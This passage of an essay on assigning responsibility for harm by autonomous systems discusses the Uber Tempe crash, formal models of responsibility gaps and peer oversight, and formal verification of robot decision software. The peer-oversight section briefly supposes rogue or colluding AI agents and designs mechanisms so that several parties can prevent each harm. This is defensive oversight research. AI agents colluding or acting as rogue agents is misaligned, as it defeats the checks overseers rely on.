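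Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft's angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of this type because of icing, but not on this aircraft.

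Elish also points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. A hospital could make the same mistake by treating every unanswered alert as the supervisor's error without asking how many robots she was watching.

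Operators do not always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s because of a software error, and both plaintiffs and the press blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the operators could not see the malfunction and partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. This is a reason to assign ownership before an accident, when nobody is looking for someone to blame. She chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they do not show how common it is. She also does not argue that the operators made no mistakes.

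### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its timeline comes from the car's data and a camera that faced Vasquez.

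| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
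| 0.2 | Begins to slow gradually and sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control at 39 mph | Takes the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers routinely met people doing so and its cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times.

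Uber chose the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to intervene, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to reduce the impact. Uber also had the Volvo's own emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise one system over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

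Uber had no document that said who was responsible for assessing risk. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. About five months before the crash, it had replaced its two-person crews with a single driver, which let it run more cars. It had cameras that faced the drivers but rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash.

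Vasquez's own failure was serious. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down. Kacianka and Pretschner had to assume that she could have braked in time, but the NTSB tested this by examining the sight lines, the lighting and the car's brakes. It found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing causes were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages.

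Prosecutors had to decide whom to blame. The case went to Yavapai County because Maricopa County had a potential conflict of interest. The Yavapai county attorney's office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). In March 2019 the county attorney, Sheila Polk, returned the case to Maricopa County for a decision about the driver, Vasquez, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post for the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty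 to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023). No one else was convicted. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee, but the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

Vasquez would have been a reasonable owner for one decision, whether to watch the road and brake, so the case is not the pure example of a moral crumple zone that it is sometimes taken to be. She had training, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and could have stopped the car. But the NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as failures become rarer, so a company that relies on constant attention has to support it.

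She fails the tests of authority and power for all the other decisions that mattered, including the delay in braking, the disabling of Volvo's braking system and the move to single drivers. Uber's later changes show that the company had that power. By the time it resumed testing nine months later, it had abolished the delay, kept Volvo's braking active, put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. It had also created a separate safety department under someone with long experience in the field. The NTSB report attributes the earlier choices to the company without naming the individuals who approved them, whereas a register would have named someone for each decision.

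### When a procedure can stand as owner

Many rows will lead to a documented process. The robot takes a detour because a procedure allows it, and on an ordinary day no individual makes any choice about it. The procedure can stand as owner if it has five things:

- a version number, so that an investigator can find the text that was in force at the time
- a named approver with authority over the decision
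- a scope that makes clear which decisions it covers
- a date of review, after which the robot may not rely on it until someone renews it
- a person who currently answers for it and has passed the four tests

The last is necessary because nobody can question a document, and the approver may have retired. A new head of logistics should have to accept, amend or withdraw the procedure when she takes the post. If a committee approved it, one person must still answer for it, or the hospital will repeat the problem of the three managers' secret ballot.

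The procedure must also constrain the robot. A sentence such as "the robot selects the most suitable route" describes what the software does without limiting its choice, so an approver who signs it has decided very little.

Uber had written rules that its staff did not always follow. The company banned drivers from using phones and covered the ban in their first week of training, but the rule was in a general booklet and drivers did not sign for it individually. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking it, fired nine and retrained the others, which strongly suggested that the rule was not working. The company also required a drug test after a crash, yet Vasquez's supervisor arrived at the scene immediately and never asked her to take one. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that people follow a procedure, and treat repeated violations as a reason to review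 it ahead of schedule.

### One owner or several

Naming one owner for a decision that many people shaped may seem unfair. The engineers who trained the detector, the manager who drew the map and the executive who set the supervisor's workload all contributed to the patient's fall. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that nobody completely controls an AI agent. If that is right, a single owner will answer partly for what others did. A hospital could even create a crumple zone deliberately by putting a junior manager's name in every row. Shared ownership would better reflect who contributed, and it would give more than one person a reason to look for problems.

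Shared ownership makes it easy for each owner to assume that another is dealing with a problem. If the head of logistics and the manufacturer's safety director jointly own the detour, each can believe that the other has considered patients on crutches. After the fall, each could refer the patient to the other.

It is better for each row to have one accountable owner, with separate duties for everyone else whose work the decision depends on. The head of logistics owns the detour. The manufacturer must tell her about the detector's weaknesses, and the physiotherapy department must tell her when its patients use the corridor. If the manufacturer withheld the test results, she still has to explain the decision to the patient, but the blame and perhaps the cost should fall mainly on the manufacturer. If two parties each insist on the final say, the row probably contains two decisions and needs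 splitting. The four tests protect against scapegoating, because a junior manager without authority or power would fail them.

This does not deal with harm caused by a combination of decisions in different rows. The detour might have been acceptable with a better detector, and the detector might have been acceptable in a corridor without patients on crutches, so both owners could say that their own decision was reasonable. Someone senior, such as the hospital's chief operating officer, therefore has to own the whole register and answer for how the decisions in it combine. She cannot do that by reading the table row by row, because it does not show which decisions can follow one another.

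## Checking the decision graph for outcomes no one answers for

The hospital and the manufacturer need a decision graph to see which decisions can follow one another. Its nodes are the points where the software or a person makes a choice, and its edges are the possible next steps. One path through this graph leads to the patient's fall: a trolley blocks the main corridor, the software takes the detour, the detector misses the crutches and the supervisor does not press stop. A program can also follow every other path, including those nobody thought of while filling in the register. Engineers use the term *model checking* for this automatic search through all the states of a formal model.

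A simple search finds actions that nobody authorised. A harder one finds harmful outcomes that no single party could have prevented.

### Authorisation before every action

For the simple search, engineers mark each node at which an owner or an approved procedure authorises an action. At a locked door, this node is a staff member's use of a badge. For a detour, it is the software step that confirms that the detour procedure is in force and that the map allows use of the corridor at that hour. The program then looks for a path that reaches a physical action without a suitable authorisation.

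"Suitable" needs a precise definition, and temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, can supply one. A natural first attempt is:

`G (act → O auth)`

Here `G` means "always" and `O` means "at some earlier point", so the formula requires that somebody or something authorised the robot at some point before each action. This is too weak, because a single authorisation in the morning would cover every detour that day. Suppose the map marks the physiotherapy corridor as closed to robots from 2:00. The robot passes through at 1:55 with a valid authorisation. At 2:05 a sensor fault makes it turn back and enter the corridor again. The formula still holds, although nobody authorised the return trip.

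The property must therefore hold for each command and not once per run:

`G (act → Y ((¬act ∧ ¬revoke) S auth))`

`Y` means "at the previous step" and `S` means "since". The robot may start down the corridor only if an authorisation came earlier and the robot has not used or lost it since. The event `revoke` includes the corridor's closing time, a withdrawal by the head of logistics and the expiry of the procedure's review date. The return trip at 2:05 now violates the property, and the program outputs the whole path as a counterexample. If several commands can be pending at once, each needs its own copy of the formula. Otherwise a badge at one door could authorise the robot to go through another.

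This search takes little computation if the graph is explicit, with every node and edge listed in a file. Besides the current node, the program has to track only whether the robot holds a valid, unused authorisation, which at most doubles the size of the graph. The program visits each node and edge of this larger graph once, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. Checking six properties on a graph with 100,000 nodes and 300,000 edges takes fewer than five million steps. The program should check the properties one at a time, because tracking six authorisations together could make the graph 64 times as large.

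However, a valid authorisation does not guarantee that any one person answers for the result. The three managers who approved the corridor by secret ballot authorised it properly, but none of them could have stopped it alone.

### Who could have forced a different outcome

To find such cases, Naumov and Tao use a model that they call a decision mechanism. It has four parts:

- a tree of decision nodes that ends in leaves, each of which has the outcome Yes or No
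- a set of parties
- at least one available action for each party at each decision node
- a rule that picks the next node from the combination of everyone's actions

All parties act simultaneously at each node, and if a party has no say there, its actions make no difference. We first assume that every party can see everything that happened earlier. For the hospital, the two outcomes can be "harm" and "no harm".

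To find the nodes from which a party can force "no harm", the program works backwards from the leaves. It starts with the set of leaves that have this outcome, then adds every node where the party has an action that leads only to nodes already in the set, whatever the others do. It repeats this step until it can add no more nodes.

A party is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if the path to it passed through a node from which that party could have forced the opposite outcome. The idea comes from the principle, discussed by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in 1969, that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. The formal version requires that the party could have guaranteed the other outcome, not just made it more likely. A mechanism is *gap-free* if at least one party is counterfactually responsible at every leaf.

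Naumov and Tao apply this to the launch of American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President must authorise a launch, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the President gives the order and one officer does not turn their key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch. A drawer for controlled drugs that opens only with two badges would have the same structure. Either badge holder could have prevented a wrongful opening, but neither could have opened the drawer alone for a patient who missed a dose.

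They prove that a mechanism of this kind is gap-free if and only if every path from the root to a leaf has a node where one party can force either outcome. They call that party a dictator at the node and the mechanism an *elected dictatorship*, because the earlier steps in effect select the party that decides.

One half of the proof is easy, because a party that could have forced either outcome at some point on the path could have forced the opposite of what happened.

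The other half of the proof considers the first node on any path in a gap-free mechanism from which someone can force an outcome. If party A can force Yes there, nobody else can force No from the same node, because the process cannot end at both. If A cannot force No either, A can keep acting to ensure Yes while the others happen to act in ways that never give A the power to force No. The process then ends at Yes, and nobody could have forced No from that node onwards. Because the mechanism is gap-free, somebody must have been able to force No at an earlier node. This is a contradiction, since nobody could force any outcome before this node, so A must be able to force both outcomes there.

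The theorem suggests remedying the managers' secret ballot by letting the hospital's chief operating officer either decide about the corridor or refer the question to the three managers. The officer, who could have decided it alone, would then answer for the result even after referring it. Similarly, in another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean who may either decide a question or refer it to a committee remains responsible whatever the committee decides.

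The theorem holds only for decisions with two outcomes. Suppose the robot can go on, wait or turn back. A supervisor rules out one of these options, and a ward manager picks from the other two. The supervisor is always responsible because she could have ruled out whichever option the ward manager chose, yet neither of them can choose freely among all three outcomes. Naumov and Tao give a similar counterexample.

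The theorem also requires someone to be responsible for good outcomes, which a hospital rarely needs. If only harm matters, it is enough that every path to harm includes a node where someone could have guaranteed safety. The two-badge drawer meets this weaker condition for wrongful openings, although neither badge holder is a dictator.

### Three detectors and a supervisor

Suppose the manufacturer buys obstacle detectors from three suppliers, and the robot moves on if at least two detectors vote "clear". The model treats each supplier as if it chose its detector's vote, although the supplier chose only the detector. A patient on crutches is ahead, but all three detectors vote "clear".

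The backward calculation starts from the leaf where the robot stops and nobody is hurt. No supplier could have guaranteed this outcome by voting "blocked", because the other two could still have outvoted it. Nobody is therefore counterfactually responsible for the injury, and the mechanism has a gap. The gap remains even if the vote was two to one, because although either supplier in the majority could have changed the result given the actual votes, neither could have guaranteed a stop regardless of how the others voted.

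Adding a supervisor who sees the vote and the patient and can stop the robot in time closes the gap for harmful outcomes. After a "clear" vote, stopping the robot leads only to "no harm", so she could have guaranteed safety and is responsible for any resulting harm if she lets the robot go on.

The gap can reopen if her screen doesn't show her enough. Suppose her camera faces forwards and shows the same empty corridor in two situations. In one, a patient on crutches is about to step out of a doorway. In the other, a porter is rushing an emergency bed close behind the robot and will crash into it if it stops.

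| Supervisor's action | Patient about to step out | Bed close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | No harm | Harm |
| Let it go on | Harm | No harm |

In each situation, one of her actions would have prevented the harm, so she counts as responsible under the definition so far whenever someone is hurt. But she had no way to know which action. Naumov and Tao make the same point about drawing straws, which Northumberland used in 2017 to settle a tied council election. Someone who draws the losing straw could have drawn the other, but it would be odd to blame him for losing.

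They therefore change the calculation for parties with incomplete information. An action now counts only if it works at every node that the party cannot tell apart from the current one. A node also counts if every possible action there leads to success, since the party then needs no knowledge. Neither stopping nor going on is safe in both of the supervisor's situations. She is no longer responsible and the suppliers still are not, so the gap returns, even though her authority and stop button have not changed. A rear camera would close the gap by letting her tell the situations apart.

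The result depends on what the hospital counts as harm. If it counted only injuries in front of the robot, stopping would always count as safe and the gap would disappear from the graph. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) avoids this mistake in an example with three factories that pollute three lakes. It counts dead fish in any lake as harm, because a factory could otherwise "prevent" harm in one lake by endangering the fish in another.

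Under incomplete information, gap-free mechanisms also no longer correspond exactly to elected dictatorships. A mechanism is still gap-free if, on every path, someone at some point knows how to force either outcome, but some gap-free mechanisms don't meet this condition. In every gap-free mechanism, each path has someone who knows how to force one outcome and has some way to force the other, perhaps without knowing it. A program that checks the hospital's graph should therefore calculate each party's responsibility directly instead of looking for dictators.

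### When several parties could have prevented the harm

If a nurse on the ward can also see the patient and stop the robot, she and the supervisor are both responsible for the injury. This is diffusion of responsibility, which in the formal model means that at least two parties are counterfactually responsible for the same outcome. Naumov and Tao give the example of a US bill that fails because the President vetoes it and Congress does not override the veto. Each can blame the other, because the President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden him.

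Naumov and Tao prove that if the parties act in turn and see all earlier choices, only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion. With two parties, one of them must be able to force any possible outcome from the start. But avoiding diffusion is a poor goal by itself, since a secret majority vote does so by never making anyone responsible for the result.

Changing the order of decisions can help avoid outcomes no one answers for. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) describes three self-driving cars approaching a junction. Each either slows down or keeps its speed, and they collide if all three do the same.

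- If they choose simultaneously, no car can guarantee safety, so there is a gap.
- If they choose in turn, the second car can differ from the first, and the third can differ from the other two if they match. The gap closes, but both the second and the third car are responsible for any collision.
- If two cars choose simultaneously and the third then responds, only the third is responsible.

Making agents act in a fixed order can create diffusion, but it cannot remove diffusion that exists when they all act at once, because any agent who could guarantee safety without seeing the others' choices can still do so after seeing some of them.

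Naumov also discusses *fragmentation*, in which different parties are responsible for different aspects of an outcome. In his example, an assistant leaves every candidate with a background in ethics off a shortlist for a research post in AI ethics. Naumov then picks someone from the shortlist who has no background in AI. The assistant caused the new researcher's lack of a background in ethics, and Naumov caused the lack of one in AI. Responsibility for the patient's fall is also split, because the head of logistics answers for the corridor and the manufacturer's safety director for the detector. A graph whose only outcomes are "harm" and "no harm" cannot show this split, so its leaves should also record where the robot was and what the detector missed.

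### What the stronger check costs

The stronger check is also fast on a tree that is written out in full. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) gives a method whose running time is proportional to the number of nodes times the length of the formula being checked. The formula for a gap has to include every party, but it does not get longer as the tree grows.

Trees are hard to check because they grow quickly. Thirty yes-or-no choices in a row produce more than a billion leaves. Engineers therefore often write a mechanism as a compact logical formula that is true for acceptable combinations of choices and false for harmful ones. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies this form for parties that each act once, in a fixed order, with knowledge of all earlier choices, and considers only harmful outcomes.

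In their setting, a mechanism is gap-free if the following holds: *for every* harmful combination of choices, *there is* a party with an alternative choice that would have been safe *for every* combination of later choices. Complexity theorists classify problems by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate in this way. A problem with three such layers that starts with "for every" belongs to the class Π3, and one with two layers belongs to Π2. Jiang and Naumov prove these results:

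| Question about a compactly written mechanism | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is it gap-free? | Π3-complete |
| Is it free of diffusion? | Π2-complete |
| Is it free of both? | Π2-complete |

"Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case of any of these three problems in polynomial time.

Checking for both properties together is easier than checking for gaps alone. Suppose some party can guarantee safety at its turn. If a later party could also affect whether harm happens, two parties could end up responsible for the same harm. In a mechanism free of diffusion, the outcome must therefore be fixed once the first party able to guarantee safety has chosen. All combinations of later choices then give the same result, so the checker doesn't need to consider each one, and the last "for every" drops out.

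These are worst cases. A single trip by the hospital robot, with six classes of decision, probably produces a tree small enough to check in full. A model of twenty robots that share lifts, doors and one supervisor might be too large for that. The hospital would then have to check parts of the model separately and justify the assumption that those parts do not affect each other.

### Peer oversight

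Naumov and Tao treat having several responsible parties as a flaw, but Mohsen and Naumov want to guarantee it. They argue that AI agents tend to be unreliable, so more than one agent should be able to prevent each harm. A mechanism has *peer k-oversight* if at least *k* parties are counterfactually responsible on every path that ends in harm. Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and three-oversight protects against two that collude. Their model also allows loops, which suits a robot that passes the same junction many times a day.

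They show how to achieve this by changing who controls which decision. They give each node a number, roughly the smallest number of wrong choices that can lead from it to harm. Nodes from which harm is certain get 0. Nodes from which one wrong choice can make harm certain get 1, as do nodes that inevitably lead to them, and so on. If every starting node is numbered at least *k*, the first party takes control of all nodes numbered 1, the second of all those numbered 2, and so on up to *k*.

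This works because a single step can lower the number by at most one, and every decision node has an option that does not lower it. A path from *k* down to 0 must therefore include a wrong choice by each of the *k* parties, and each party could have prevented the harm by never making one. So *k* parties are always enough, however many the original design had. If a starting node has a number below *k*, no distribution of control can provide *k*-oversight. The procedure takes polynomial time on an explicit graph.

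The path to the patient's fall requires three wrong choices: taking the detour, failing to slow down and failing to stop the robot. The register assigns these decisions to the head of logistics, the manufacturer's safety director and the manufacturer's head of remote support, which gives three-oversight on paper. Because the last two work for the same company, only two organisations provide independent protection. If the supervisor's screen does not show the patient, she has no real option to stop the robot, and only two of the three decisions can still prevent the fall.

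The hospital should use these numbers to find weak points. At a starting node numbered 1, a single wrong choice can lead to harm, so the hospital should add a safeguard there. It should not use the algorithm to assign owners, because the algorithm doesn't account for what people know. The algorithm would give one party control of every last-chance decision in the hospital, from drawer locks to emergency stops, and that party would fail the test of knowledge for most of them.

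Oversight can coexist with clear accountability because each of the three owners answers for a different decision. Dividing responsibility among them after an accident is a separate problem. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) addresses it with the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint result.

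### Responsibility for the gap itself

Where a responsibility gap remains, someone may still be responsible for the gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviewed. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible; otherwise, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible person. They call this *second-order* responsibility. A party has it if harm occurred, nobody was counterfactually responsible for the harm, and the party could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for any harm. If the chair fell ill and nobody replaced her, there would be a second-order gap, and the next step would be to look for third-order responsibility.

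For example, suppose the three managers now vote openly and in turn, and a majority for "yes" lets the robot into the corridor and leads to harm. If the first two vote yes, the third vote cannot change the result. Neither of the first two could have guaranteed a "no", so there is a responsibility gap. But either of them could have voted no, and a "yes" result would then have needed the third manager's vote, making the third manager responsible for it. The first two managers are therefore both second-order responsible.

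Jiang and Naumov prefer second-order responsibility to group responsibility, which blames the smallest group that could have prevented the harm together. They argue that group responsibility creates a circle of blame, whereas second-order responsibility falls on one individual in their example of three polluting factories. In the managers' vote, however, two people share second-order responsibility.

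They also prove that if *n* parties each act once in a fixed order and harm was avoidable at the outset, somebody is always responsible at order *n* or below. Checking whether order *d* is enough is Π(2d+1)-complete for compactly written mechanisms, so each extra order raises the complexity by two levels. For *d* = 1, this is the Π3 result for ordinary gaps. Shi had earlier proved a much weaker limit for a more general model in which parties can act repeatedly. In that model, the gap is certain to vanish only at an order one below the number of leaves, which means order 2ⁿ − 1 for *n* yes-or-no choices.

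If someone is always responsible at a high enough order, a hospital that accepted any order could never fail the check. Shi suggests that an ordinary gap often means that managers assigned tasks badly, while a second-order gap often means that leaders failed to define the managers' roles. Both are useful to know, but an injured patient gains little from an answer several steps removed from the robot. The second order is a sensible limit, with the result entered in the register. For a row with no owner, for example, the second-order party would be the chief operating officer, who owns the register as a whole.

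The same reasoning might apply to the supervisor's screen. The head of remote support could have installed a rear camera, which would have made the supervisor responsible for any harm that followed. But these theorems assume that everyone sees all earlier choices, and Shi leaves mechanisms with incomplete information to future work.

### Other definitions of responsibility

Under counterfactual responsibility, none of the three detectors' suppliers is responsible, even though all three detectors were wrong. Each supplier can argue that the other two detectors' errors would have led to the same outcome. This result is not entirely surprising, because Frankfurt described cases in which the principle behind the definition fails.

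*Best-effort* responsibility gives a better answer. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three people who vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all vote to kill it. None could have saved it alone, but most people would hold all three responsible, because each could have voted to spare it. A party fails to make its best effort if another action would have been at least as good whatever the others did, and better in at least one case. With a patient in the robot's path, a "blocked" vote is never worse than a "clear" vote and sometimes prevents the injury, so every supplier whose detector voted "clear" is responsible.

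This definition works only if everyone acts once and at the same time. Mohsen and Naumov see no clear way to extend it to decisions made in sequence, so it could not cover the supervisor who acts after the vote. The hospital could still apply it to the vote alone and require each supplier to explain its detector's error.

Another rival definition, responsibility for *seeing to it*, assigns responsibility to the party whose action removed the last chance of a different outcome. It identifies no responsible party in the detector example, because no single vote settles the result. In the two-badge drawer example, a badge holder who refuses is responsible for the patient missing the dose, because the refusal makes that outcome certain.

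Shi also requires that the party was able to bring about the outcome at the start and kept that ability throughout. Without this condition, a doctor who ignored a dying patient for six days and cured her on the seventh would deserve full credit for the cure, although the patient could have died before then. Shi proves that with two parties and full information, someone is always responsible either counterfactually or for seeing to the outcome, unless the outcome was inevitable from the start.

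A gap can still occur with three parties. Shi's example is Barry Beach, who was in prison in Montana for murder. The governor could grant him clemency only if a state board recommended it, and in December 2014 a legislator introduced a bill to let the governor decide alone. Suppose the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused to recommend clemency. Neither could have guaranteed Beach's release, because the governor might have refused. The board would have removed his last chance, but it could not have ensured from the start that he stayed in prison, since the legislature could have let the governor act without it. Nobody would have been responsible in either sense, although both the legislature and the board would have been responsible for the gap. In fact, the state's House of Representatives approved the bill, and the governor granted clemency in November 2015.

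Naumov counts a party as responsible if either definition applies. This can close some gaps, such as the one at the two-badge drawer. But Mohsen and Naumov find that including responsibility for seeing to harm does not raise the highest level of peer oversight a mechanism can achieve.

The main danger of the seeing-to-it definition is that it tends to hold only the last to act responsible, which can turn that person into a moral crumple zone. This happens in Naumov's model of the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, where the driver can brake or leave control to the autopilot, the autopilot can brake or hand control back, and the driver then has a final chance to brake. If nobody brakes, the driver and the autopilot are both counterfactually responsible, but only the driver saw to it that the pedestrian died.

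In Tempe, however, the software sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the driver to brake, so she never had the final chance that the model gives her. Without that node in the model, the autopilot's failure to brake removed the last chance to save Herzberg, and responsibility for seeing to her death moves to the autopilot's side. The driver remains counterfactually responsible because she could have braked earlier.

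For the hospital, counterfactual responsibility is the best main test. It matches the power that every owner in the register must have, and it does not depend on who acted last. But it too gives wrong answers if the graph includes choices nobody really had or leaves out steps the robot can take. Ward staff and timed trials can show what the supervisor is able to do, but showing that the software follows the graph requires proofs about its code.

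## Proving what the robot's decision software will do

A correct graph offers no protection if the software doesn't follow it. Suppose the graph requires a staff member's badge before the robot enters a ward, but a programmer has added a rule that lets the robot enter when its request times out. Every check on the graph will still pass. Yet if someone props open the door of an isolation ward and nobody answers the robot's request, the robot will enter without the required badge.

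Engineers can rule out such errors by proving properties of the software itself, but they cannot do this for all of it. A single camera image has more possible values than any program could check, and the motor controller handles continuous quantities such as speed. Engineers therefore put the important choices into a small, separate program and prove properties of that program.

### A decision program small enough to check

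*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes an architecture with three levels: hardware, continuous control and a decision-maker. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot flies to a destination, and the decision-maker acts only if the destination changes or something goes wrong. The control software monitors sensor values and sends the decision-maker yes-or-no reports, such as whether fuel pressure has fallen below a threshold. Because the decision-maker rarely uses the exact values, it has a finite number of situations to handle, which a program can search.

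Their decision-maker is a *rational agent*, a program with explicit reasons for its choices. It stores beliefs, goals and intentions, which are the goals it is currently acting on. A belief here is only an entry in a list, which sensor reports can add or remove. The programmer writes plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a series of actions. In Gwendolen, an agent language designed for verification, simplified plans for the hospital robot's ward doors might look like this:

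```
+!deliver(Ward) : { B at_door(Ward), B access_granted(Ward) }
    <- enter(Ward);
+!deliver(Ward) : { B at_door(Ward), ~B access_granted(Ward) }
    <- request_access(Ward), *access_granted(Ward);
```

Both plans apply when the robot has the goal of delivering to a ward and believes (`B`) that it is at the door. If it believes it has access, it enters. If not (`~`), it requests access and waits (`*`) until it believes it does.

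This form suits attribution because each plan can include the number of the register row it implements. The plan's condition then corresponds to the limits in that row, and an investigator can see which condition allowed the robot to act.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) recommends explicit rules of this kind for high-level decisions, with machine learning confined to tasks that suit it better, such as recognising objects. However, somebody has to write all the rules, and some problems are hard to express as rules. Farrell and colleagues add that learned approaches typically scale better. The hospital's register has only six classes of decision, so the extra work seems worthwhile.

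However, the important decisions must go through the agent. A route planner can score different paths and choose a detour by itself. If this robot's planner did so, no proof about the agent would cover the detour. The planner should only calculate the routes, and the agent should choose whether to take a detour, wait or turn back.

### From a rule to a proof

The engineers next state a property in temporal logic, extended with symbols for the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. For the ward doors, it could be:

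`□ (A enter(ward) → B access_granted(ward))`

Here `□` means "always" and `A` refers to the agent's most recent action. The formula requires that the robot never enters a ward unless it believes someone has granted access. To match the graph's rule of one authorisation per command, the agent must also delete this belief when the robot leaves the ward. Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified a similar property, drawn from the UK's Rules of the Air, for an unmanned aircraft. It requires that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance to taxi.

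The engineers then identify every report that can reach the agent and replace the sensors with a generator that supplies these reports at random. The model checker explores both outcomes of each random choice. If the agent at the ward door receives five yes-or-no reports, there are 32 combinations each time. It makes sense to include combinations that may seem impossible, because a faulty sensor could produce them. In a check of a cruise control agent, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) included cases where the driver was braking and accelerating at once. To limit the search, the engineers let the reports change only when the agent acts, which assumes that the agent reasons instantly.

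The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to any earlier fork and take the other branch. AJPF continues until it has covered every possible run or found one that violates the property. For the programmer's timeout rule, the counterexample would be a run in which the robot requests access, the request times out and the robot enters. Most model checkers examine a separate model of the software, but AJPF examines the code that the agent will run in service, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out. The check is done beforehand, so it does not slow the robot down.

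Engineers can then combine the result with assumptions about the world. For a search-and-rescue robot on a small grid, AJPF proved that if the agent never believes it sees a survivor, it eventually believes it has visited every square. This alone does not guarantee that the robot finds a survivor, but ordinary logic shows that it will if its sensors and motors work correctly and the survivor stays still. The proof fails if the survivor can move. Writing these assumptions down is useful because the hospital can then make someone answerable for each one. The supplier of the door system, for example, could answer for the assumption that a "granted" message follows only from a valid badge.

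### Eleven properties of a satellite team

The most detailed case in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* concerns satellites in low Earth orbit. They need autonomy because they are visible to a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. Each satellite must take a position in a formation. It has thrusters along three axes, each with two fuel lines, and its decision-making agent can switch lines if one breaks.

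The developers did not originally write the code with verification in mind. They tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and on physical models, which they could push off course. Only then did they apply the model checker, on a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory. It proved these properties:

| Agent and conditions | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
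| One satellite, no faults | If planning and flight succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, no faults | If flight succeeds, it eventually believes it is in position or never believes it has a plan to get there | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, any thruster may break | If planning succeeds, it eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
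| One satellite, one particular thruster may break | If planning, flight and repair succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Leader of four satellites | If all four respond, it eventually believes they are in a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader of four satellites | It never believes it has given one satellite two positions | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Leader of four satellites | It never believes it has given two satellites the same position | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
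| Follower | If planning and flight succeed, it eventually believes it has told the leader that it is in position | 472 | 3 min 34 s |
| Follower | It reports that it is in position only if it believes so | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| Leader, changing formations | If all four respond, it eventually believes they are in a square | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s |
| Leader, changing formations | If all four respond, then whenever it believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

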